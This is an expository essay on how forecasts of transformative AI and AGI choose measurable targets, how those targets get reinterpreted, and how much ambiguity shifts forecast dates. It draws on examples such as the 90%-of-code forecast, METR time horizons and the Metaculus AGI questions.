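# Choosing progress metrics that resist reinterpretation when forecasting transformative AI

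## What a forecast of transformative AI has to specify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. Funders, governments and AI companies plan around guesses about when it will arrive, and a small research field works on improving them. A forecast assigns a probability or a date to an event, called the forecasting target. The target must be described clearly enough that people can later agree on whether the event happened. Writing such a description has turned out to be hard, even when it looks like a plain number.

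In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told the Salesforce chief Marc Benioff that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, though not uniformly. At about the same time, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked at Anthropic and concluded in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the forecast had not come true.

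The two disagreed about which code to count, but barely about what Anthropic's model Claude could do. Both accepted that it wrote around 90% of the code on some teams, which Greenblatt thought were a minority, and less on others. Greenblatt counted lines merged into a shared code base, averaged over the whole company, and put the AI share at something like 50%. Greenblatt thought the share was probably closer to 90% if it also included every script that somebody ran once and threw away.

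A forecast about AI-written code also has to specify whose code it counts. Greenblatt charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic's code. The Information took it to be about all code and published Claude's assessment, which gave the forecast an F and estimated that AI generates about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reaches production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence for those percentages, but The Information's reading of the forecast is a natural one.

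Meanwhile the share kept rising. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, put it at "pretty much 100%" across the company, according to Fortune's *100 percent of code at Anthropic and OpenAI is now AI-written* (2026). Two months later Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) conceded that AI might well be producing 90% of all new lines of code in the world, but added that much of this was software nobody would otherwise have written. Depending on the reading, Amodei was right on time, right some months late, or right about a quantity that no longer meant what listeners had assumed. The difference in date between two reasonable readings of one target is its date shift, which here is several months on a six-month forecast.

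### The parts of a forecast

Most people wanted to know from Amodei how far AI had taken over programming. The share of lines written by AI is a proxy for that, a measurable quantity that a forecaster uses in place of the thing people care about. Operationalisation means turning a concept into a statement that observations can settle. Greenblatt had to do this after the fact, in an appendix. He would count merged code, including code that humans would never have got round to writing, provided it is the sort of thing they might have written. He would exclude what AIs generate during their own training, synthetic data and probably one-off scripts.

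On a forecasting platform, each question has resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for when it counts as answered, and how. The resolver is the person, panel or data source that applies them. Amodei's forecast had neither, so Amodei, Greenblatt and The Information each acted as resolver and wrote their own rules. The forecast was also open to reinterpretation, a change after a forecast is made in what people take its target to mean or how they measure it.

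### Transformative AI and AGI

If "90% of code" can go this wrong, "transformative" is not going to be easier. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI "roughly and conceptually" as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Because this left so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer definition, which any one of three things would satisfy:

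- AI able to do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI able to do the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs in 2016, or over 50% of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

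The item about jobs and wages covers what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The other two apply only if people can identify what caused a transition, which may take historians a generation. Karnofsky conceded that the longer definition was still far from precise and that neither version strictly implies the other.

"Comparable to" is also loose. World output grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, and by one estimate roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Based on total output alone, someone could argue that the computer age has already met the standard.

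Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, avoided this by looking at acceleration. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she told Daniel Filan (2021) that she defines transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, a deliberately extreme standard. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. With transformative AI it would double every two and a half, which means growth of around 30% a year.

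Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do whatever intellectual work a human can, but it has no canonical definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, collects several. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. Some expert surveys use the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, while other forecasters require AI to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI generally requires less breadth than AGI, since a system with large gaps in its abilities could still transform the world through science alone, but it sets a far higher bar for effects on the world.

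Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts tend to treat as one: a capability exists somewhere, people deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. AI may spread much faster because software is distributed over the internet, but the stages remain different events. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

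People use "AGI" and "transformative AI" interchangeably. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines were bad because Cotra's 2020 report put the median for AGI thirty years away. One respondent pointed out that her 2050 median was for transformative AI, and did not think it obvious that her timelines had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. A 2050 median is still plausible if the target is tenfold growth, but it looks far too late if the target is AGI in one of the weaker senses.

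### What "precipitates" leaves open

Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI depends on the verb "precipitates", and an example from Zach Stein-Perlman shows how that verb can leave the arrival date unclear. Suppose the AI of 2025 would take ten years to bring about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution if AI progress then stopped, while the AI of 2026 would take one year. Progress continues, and the 2026 systems transform the world by 2027. Transformative AI could then be said to have arrived in 2025, 2026 or 2027.

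A forecast of transformative AI has to specify which event it dates. Suppose the AI systems of 2025 could have set off the transition, but more slowly than the 2026 systems that actually did, and the transition itself was visible in 2027. People who agree on all these facts could still give different dates for transformative AI. The date is 2026 if "precipitates" refers to the systems that actually set off the transition, 2025 if it is when AI became capable of doing so, and 2027 if it is when the transition could be seen.

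Sufficiency also sets no obvious minimum level of capability. Some forecasters believe that existing AI would transform the world given enough time. If sufficiency is the test, they have to say that transformative AI is already here, and the term no longer marks the event people were worried about. Stein-Perlman adds that whether a system precipitates anything depends on the world as well as on the system. The same model may set off nothing for years in an economy of cautious firms and strict licensing.

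Open Philanthropy's own explanation of its definition widens the spread of possible readings. It found that most readers misunderstood the definition and pictured something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. In a note correcting them, it explained that the impact need only be more or less "locked in" by the forecast date, even if it hasn't happened yet, as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been by 1810. Even if they were, nobody in 1810 could have verified it well enough to settle a bet.

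Cotra's version does handle Stein-Perlman's example. She calls a model transformative if, dropped into the world today, it would double the economy within a couple of years, so the 2026 AI presumably counts and the slow 2025 AI presumably doesn't. But the test is hypothetical, and no statistical office measures what growth would be if everyone used a technology. The test would also exclude AI that remade society over 150 years while growth stayed at 1%, even if machines ended up in charge.

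### Four kinds of measurable target

Most working forecasts therefore put some measurable quantity in the concept's place, and four families cover nearly all of them.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a system gets right. Dan Hendrycks and others have built a score for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that it compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

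A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation group METR publishes the main series of these estimates, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project consider the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Cotra's framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this gives the forecaster something concrete to project.

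Economic automation targets measure how much work AI does or could do, as a share of tasks, work hours or wages. Tom Davidson, in work for Open Philanthropy, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020.

### Settling the question or asking the right one

Any of these can be defined precisely enough to settle, but the answer may still not matter. *Best practices*, from a dictionary of AI forecasting terms, gives the example of a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone. The question's author has a military clash in mind, but the answer would also be yes if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and killed someone. The dictionary calls this a spurious resolution, meaning that the question's wording settles it in a way its author did not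 intend. In the dictionary's AI example, the US government nationalises Ford for reasons to do with cars, which counts as nationalising "an AI lab" because Ford has a self-driving research division.

The concept of transformative AI, by contrast, captures what matters, but there may be no way to settle when it has arrived. Cotra told Filan that the definition isolates what a funder cares about but is less concrete as a result. So she forecast a proxy, the date at which somebody could afford the computation to train a transformative model, and then had to argue about how that date might differ from the arrival of transformative AI itself. Transformative AI might come earlier if many specialised models did the job together, or later if data or training environments ran short.

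In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks a vague target is often better than a precise one. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for being inside it, and rope themselves together, even though they won't be able to say at which step they entered. Ord's own threshold is AI capable enough to cause civilisational change, such as AI that could take over from humanity if misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that these milestones differ a good deal and that people would argue for years over whether any had been reached.

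Ord agreed that they were vague and could diverge, but knew of no verifiable definition that would serve the same purpose, which was to tell people the date by which their work on AI must have had its effect. One more precise question that forecasters use is the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A planner who has that date still needs to forecast how it relates to, for instance, the deadline for solving alignment. The question also draws attention to its own details, because the date depends on the last 1% of jobs. Humans may keep some of those jobs for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have nothing to do with why anyone asked the question.

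Needing this further forecast is a drawback, and the forecast can change a lot. The AI Futures Project's forecasters use METR's trend to predict the date of an "automated coder", an AI that could take over a leading lab's programming. To do so, each has to estimate how long a time horizon such a system needs. In 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his estimate from three years to one because a new Claude model had been so impressive. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by roughly half a year if the horizon doubles every four months. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) divides the weight among three anchoring methods. One of them uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder is much less uncertain than the required time horizon.

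Ord's defence works best when the forecast date is far away, though, as the analogy implies. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, so a two-year shift in the date is negligible. But Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was four years away, and two years is half of that. Ord already finds AGI "a bit misty", and a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current systems qualify. The defence also doesn't cover careless use of terms. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview, lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" as a common mistake.

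Vague targets are a problem mostly because they make forecasts hard to score. The usual score for a probability, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036. If we treat that as exactly 10%, the forecast gets a nearly perfect 0.01 if the resolver says no in 2036 and a very poor 0.81 if the resolver says yes. Karnofsky meant the longer definition to help people decide "by their own judgment" whether transformative AI had arrived, so each reader is a separate resolver and may reach a different answer. Forecasters with targets like this cannot learn from their record, and nobody else can use it to decide whom to trust.

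Once Greenblatt had settled on merged lines of code at Anthropic as the metric, he could compare forecasts. Amodei's wording implied about a 65% chance within six months. Greenblatt guessed that his own distribution, had he written one down, would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which means putting slightly more than twice the probability on what happened. That is a small difference, and the guess is generous to Greenblatt, but no one can calculate even that much for "transformative". Sarma and colleagues say the lack of resolved forecasts is one of the field's main weaknesses. They also recognize a drawback of the remedy, which is that platforms have to write verifiable criteria that narrow the target, and narrower targets probably yield earlier dates.

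A forecaster can at least put the link in writing. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* proposes formal Bayesian networks that connect rigorous questions to the propositions decisions depend on. In the simplest case, let M be a measurable milestone and T the vague thing that matters, both by the same date. Then

P(T) = P(T | M) × P(M) + P(T | not M) × P(not M).

Suppose a milestone M has a 60% chance of happening, and transformative AI (T) has a 30% chance if M happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. P(T) is then 20%. Raising the 30% to 70% brings P(T) to 44%, though nothing about the milestone has changed. Separating these probabilities lets two people who agree on every benchmark see that they disagree about the chance of T given M. A resolver can score their forecasts of M when the date comes, but can't score their forecasts of T given M until somebody can say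 whether T happened.

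## How a target changes meaning after the forecast

A resolver can score a measurable milestone fairly only if it still means what it meant when the forecaster gave a probability.

Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, introduced an open database of 76 questions about AI progress. The accompanying post, *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database*, lists six ways in which such questions fail. Three of them allow a question's meaning to change after the forecast. A question is ambiguous if it uses a term with many meanings, such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge". It is underspecified if its criteria don't cover something that could well happen, such as a journal article finding that speech recognition outperforms people in business meetings but does worse than them nearly everywhere else. It may also resolve spuriously, when an outcome meets only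 the literal wording of the criteria.

The remaining failures make a question less informative without changing what it means. The answer may depend on something irrelevant, as the date of a superhuman Angry Birds player depends mostly on whether anyone with money cares about the game. The question's author may have picked a bad number, such as 100% of jobs, when 99.999% would give a very different date. Or the scoring may reward dishonesty, as when a platform asks whether the world will end, because nobody would be alive to be rewarded for correctly answering yes.

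All of these faults exist when the author writes the question. A sound question can also change meaning later because somebody replaces the test or the people who apply it. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives a 60% chance that "by the end of 2028, an AI system will translate contracts better than professional translators". The AI has to beat the professionals' average on a test run by a translators' institute, whose staff decide the outcome. The meaning of this forecast can change in seven ways.

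| Route | What happens to the translation forecast |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous term | AI beats part-time freelancers but loses to sworn court translators, and both groups are "professional". |
| Uncovered case | AI wins on Spanish contracts and loses on Japanese ones, and the criteria don't mention languages. |
| Spurious resolution | The test contracts turn up online with their translations, and a system wins by copying them. |
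| Replaced instrument | The institute retires the test in 2027 and publishes a harder one under the same name. |
| Revised baseline | The institute tests the professionals again, and their average rises from 71 to 80. An AI score of 75 used to be enough. |
| Changed resolver | The institute replaces its staff with an AI grader that prefers literal translations. |
| Moved threshold | An AI beats the average, and the institute then announces that "better" means better than the top tenth. |

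In forecasts of AGI, the ambiguous term is the target itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim against five families of definition. The claim was supported under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, a psychometric profile or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the result is more a demonstration than a finding, but the disagreement between definitions is hard to dismiss. Aguilera Briones also argues that "AGI" became a fundraising label before it had testable content, and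 that parties with incompatible interests supplied the content afterwards, which is a case of the moved threshold across a whole field.

Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a real case of spurious resolution, involving a prediction-market contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the market settled on no.

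Changing the resolver can change how a question resolves, even when the criteria are careful. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions that had already passed a strict filter for ambiguity. Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro disagreed on 131 of them. A tiebreaker built on Claude Opus 4.5 annulled five of the disputed questions, while the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. For one question about US transport grants, Gemini relied on a "last updated" stamp on the current web page. Opus either looked up archived copies from the right period or concluded that nobody could verify the answer. A human expert who checked 100 of the questions would have annulled three, each because the data source was unavailable.

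### Updating and reinterpreting

Forecasters should change their minds. If the translation forecaster drops from 60% to 30% in 2027 because progress has slowed, the target stays the same and a resolver can score both numbers. The forecaster may also decide that the test was a bad one and switch to another, which is honest too as long as it counts as a new forecast and the old one keeps its original terms. It becomes reinterpretation when the forecaster uses the new meaning to score the old forecast, for example by explaining, after AI falls short in 2028, that "contracts" always meant simple ones.

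A fair way to check a reinterpretation is to ask whether the forecaster would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. But this requires an original meaning to compare with. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code had no written criteria, so nobody can show that a later reading departs from what it originally meant.

Resolving a question by its exact wording isn't always more honest than resolving it by its intent. Gil suggests that when a question's author can't find wording that matches the intent, some ambiguity may help, because it lets a trusted arbiter decide by what the question was meant to ask. Forecasters lose little if they can predict how the arbiter will decide.

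Honest corrections can also move a target. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in the statistics behind its time horizons. A penalty in the old method had made each model's estimated success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. METR explained the error and published the old and new numbers together, but a forecast that a model would reach some horizon by some date could have been true on the old numbers and false on the new ones. The forecaster needed to say in advance whether the first published figure or the latest revision counts.

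### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes out what lies behind a benchmark result. With the subscripts simplified, the equation is

Y(m, b, v, p, r, j, t) = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε.

Y is the reported score. θ is the underlying ability of model m at date t, which can't be observed directly and may have several dimensions. The function h turns ability into a score, and each version v of a benchmark b has its own h. The protocol p covers the prompts, the tools and the software around the model. The resource budget r is how much computation the model may use on the test, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is error. Costa doesn't estimate any of these terms from data. The equation is an accounting identity, useful for showing what we assume when we read a trend line. A line through five years of scores measures growth in ability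 only if everything except θ stayed constant or someone corrected for the changes.

Even a forecast that names a model and a date can be ambiguous about both. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer one was the first model to solve both of the institute's simulated network attacks from end to end. Whether "Mythos Preview" could solve both therefore depends on which checkpoint is meant. The date could be the day a company finished a model, released it or let someone test it, and a forecast that doesn't specify which leaves room for the date to shift by weeks or months.

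One benchmark name can also cover several tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and finds a different prompt in each. The difference hardly matters on that test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and other settings, one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no larger than the noise between identical runs. The outcome of a forecast with a 77% threshold would still depend on that noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.

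The protocol matters much more for agents. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it, changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Companies also change protocols between releases. On the AIME mathematics contest, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 attempts for one model and 8 for a later one, then apparently dropped voting and added tools, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. A trend through those scores reflects both progress in the models and changes in how OpenAI ran them.

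The effect of the resource budget depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues let models use ten times the usual number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and average scores rose by about 12 points. A still larger increase added about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, added only 0.3 points. The two large gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath sample had just 12 problems, so the averages are rough. Dividing a gap in points by the yearly rise in scores converts it into a gap in time. If the best score on some test climbs 24 points a year, a 12-point gap means that a forecaster who assumed the small budget and a resolver who uses the large one will disagree by six months.

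A target can also change meaning when the AI model that judges the answers is replaced. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the model that compared them. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest judge agreed with the correct verdict 46% of the time and the next size up 62%. Better judges were less biased but still not neutral. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger ones, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Upgrading the judge can therefore move a system above or below a threshold even though the system hasn't changed.

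Costa says a dated forecast needs three things besides a score: the exact quantity to be estimated, the variable along which it should progress (usually time or training compute), and a rule for when it crosses the threshold. The rule is easy to forget, but METR's confidence intervals often stretch a factor of two either way, so "reaches a 40-hour horizon" has quite different dates depending on whether the central estimate or the bottom of the interval has to pass 40 hours.

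### How far the date moves

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the date shift has a simple formula. Suppose the quantity is now Q₀ and doubles every D months, so that after t months it is

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/D).

It reaches a threshold T when t₁ = D × log2(T/Q₀). Now suppose someone else reads the target more strictly and always gets a number k times smaller. On that reading the threshold falls only once the original quantity has reached k × T, which happens at

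t₂ = D × log2(kT/Q₀) = t₁ + D × log2(k).

The date shift is therefore D × log2(k). The logarithm counts doublings, so it is 1 when k is 2, 2 when k is 4 and about 3.3 when k is 10. The shift does not depend on the threshold or the starting level, so two people who disagree by a factor of four are two doublings apart whether the target is near or remote.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that its forecasts were robust to measurement error. Time horizons were then doubling about every seven months, so even a tenfold error would move an arrival date by only about two years (3.3 doublings, or 23 months). Changing the required success rate also moves the date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15, about a quarter as long. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that once AI can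 do a task half the time, it should be able to do it 80% of the time two doublings, or 14 months, later. The paper also proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under that model, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, a lag of three and a half to four years.

The same ambiguity shifts the date a target is met by far more when the quantity grows slowly. For example, one forecaster might predict that the computing power of the world's AI chips will reach some level, without saying whether chips sitting in warehouses count. Another might predict that world output will reach some level, without saying whether it includes unpaid housework and care. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimated that installed Nvidia computing power doubled every 9.8 months between 2019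 and 2024, which is a realistic growth rate for the chips. World output doubles about every 25 years.

| Factor between the readings | Date shift for AI chips | Date shift for world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 9.8 months | 25 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 83 years |

If the looser reading doubles the total in both cases, the chip forecasters' dates are less than a year apart, while the output forecasters' dates are a generation apart. Forecasts of a fast-growing quantity can therefore tolerate considerable vagueness about what it includes. The exception is a yes-or-no question with a fixed deadline, where a shift of a week can change the answer.

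### When two readings grow at different rates

All of this assumes that k stays constant. Suppose two ways of measuring time horizons both give one hour today, but the horizon doubles every four months by the first measure and every seven by the second. Since k is 1 today, the formula predicts no date shift. But a 16-hour horizon is four doublings away, so it arrives after 16 months by the first measure and 28 by the second. A 1,024-hour horizon, roughly half a working year, is ten doublings away, so it arrives after 40 or 70 months. The gap between the two dates grows from one year to two and a half, and it keeps growing as the threshold rises.

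The doubling time of AI's time horizon depends on what counts as task time. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, whose makers had estimated how long each task takes a person, it got a doubling time of under three months instead of seven. METR suspected that this was partly because the SWE-bench estimates leave out the time a programmer needs to get to know the code. If that always took half an hour, a 35-minute task would count as 5 minutes, and a task of four and a half hours would count as four hours. If AI progressed from the short task to the long one in a year, its horizon would grow almost eightfold with the half hour included and 48-fold without it, so the doubling time would be about four months or about two.

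A new version of a test can also change the measured growth rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's estimate of progress became much faster when version 1.1 of its suite replaced some flawed tasks and added longer ones. Costa compared the two versions and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally make better use of large token budgets, so scores tracked at a small fixed budget will probably show slower progress than scores tracked at a large one.

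Even under a single interpretation of the time horizon, its doubling time may not stay constant. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks get barely harder for AI as human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They accept the exponential trend that METR observed, but if AI ability rose at a steady pace, horizons would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

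Growth in time horizons could also slow because growth in training compute slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizons as growing in proportion to training compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. The model assumes that AI can't speed up its own research through software alone, which many forecasters would dispute. If doubling times did lengthen, date shifts would lengthen in proportion, so a fourfold disagreement over time horizons that shifts the date by eight months at a four-month doubling time would shift it by two years at a twelve-month doubling time.

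### Five questions for comparing metrics

Five questions make it possible to compare metrics as different as a benchmark score and a share of wages.

1. How exact is the wording? Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, borrows a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant answer the question, or would they have to ask what you meant?
2. Who controls the instrument? Aguilera Briones would ask who wrote the threshold, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. A company that certifies its own milestone may well be right, but it has an obvious interest in the answer.
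3. How long will the instrument last? METR published version 1.1 of its task suite at the end of January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart. A forecast for 2030 on that suite is really a forecast about some successor that nobody has written yet.
4. How large is the date shift? This takes an estimate of the factor between reasonable readings and of the doubling time, plus a check that the readings grow at the same rate.
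5. How far is the metric from transformation? Dafoe wants the target to be reached if the important event happens or nearly happens, and missed if it doesn't, both with probability close to 1. Intermediate scores are especially hard to judge by this standard. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, as Sarma and colleagues point out, depending on what is in the other 20%.

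## Disputed resolutions on forecasting platforms and in bets

One of the most quoted dates for AGI comes from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public and publishes the median. Anthony (2020) opened the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020, and about 1,800 people have forecast it since.

The question's title is vague, but its criteria are specific. A single unified system must pass a certain kind of Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. A typical college-educated person should find all of these tasks easy.

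In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the exam, which left only the game. But those are three different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. Each of the three passes is also open to dispute.

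### The "weakly general AI" question, test by test

**The Turing test** has to be "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. Its silver medal was for a program that could fool the judges in text alone. No program ever won the silver medal, and the contest last ran in 2019, so deciding what counts as a test of that type now takes judgment. Metaculus's administrators read old transcripts, saw that judges had asked the chatbots trick questions about pronouns, and concluded that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges.

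That ruling affects whether GPT-4.5 counts as having passed. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a person side by side picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But the judges were students and paid online participants, and the conversations lasted five minutes. GPT-4.5 passes on a lenient reading of the criterion, but the experiment doesn't settle the question on the administrators' reading. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Mollick counted it as passed before the game, but mostly because he accepted an easier version.

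**Winograd schemas** are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to know that "it" is the trophy. To meet this criterion, a system needs to score 90% on a robust set of these, such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable set where people score at least 90%. Mollick credits GPT-3 with meeting it, which appears to be wrong. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and at most 78% on WinoGrande, and even GPT-4 got 87.5% on WinoGrande. Current models are much stronger and probably meet the criterion, but anyone using Mollick's list to date the milestone would be wrong by years.

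The Metaculus question requires a system to match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that was a score of 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023, and there is little doubt that today's models can meet this requirement. But the training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed if they are "arguably distinct from SAT exams", according to the criteria reproduced by Our World in Data (2023). Every leading model probably breaks this condition, because AI companies train on web text that includes many SAT papers and worked solutions. The companies don't publish a list of their training data. To satisfy the condition strictly, a company would have to filter its data and train a model again.

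Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps, and rewards are so rare that AI systems have trouble learning from them. The criterion requires a system to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play (21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second), using only the screen and the standard controls. In 2018, OpenAI built a specialised agent that occasionally finished the first level, but it trained on about two billion frames. Mollick still listed the criterion as unmet in 2026. The criterion limits how long the system may play but not what it may read, and the web has maps and walkthroughs of the whole game. A model that had memorised a map or walkthrough would meet the wording without showing the ability to explore that presumably made the game worth including.

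**Unity** means that the system is integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. The author added that this requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs joined together, not to test introspection. One critic objected that a company could fine-tune an existing model on all the tests at once. The same weights would then handle everything and the model could talk about what it was doing, but it would be no more general than before. The requirement could also be too strict. A chatbot might write its own game-playing program, train it and run it, which is arguably more impressive than playing the game directly, but a strict resolver could call the result two systems.

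Only the game and perhaps the strict Turing test still require something that AI might not be able to do. The other conditions depend on records that companies don't publish or on tests that nobody has much reason to run.

### The stronger question and the growth questions

Metaculus has a second question, on "the first general AI system", without the word "weakly". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the criteria from March 2026, and they are harder in almost every respect:

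- The system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.
- It can control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- It averages at least 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions, usually called MMLU, that Dan Hendrycks and others compiled from dozens of academic and professional subjects.
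- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Leading models passed 90% on MMLU in 2024. The forecasting question originally also required at least 75% on every subject, but that minimum had been removed by March 2026. Removing it was probably sensible, because some subjects contain many questions with wrong answer keys, but it changed the target after people had made forecasts.

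The play-money prediction market Manifold copied the question's resolution rules. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author. The answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If a committee decides in 2029 that a system announced in 2027 had met every criterion, the answer is 2027. A forecaster who said 2029 because they expected no one to try building the model car until then would be wrong by two years.

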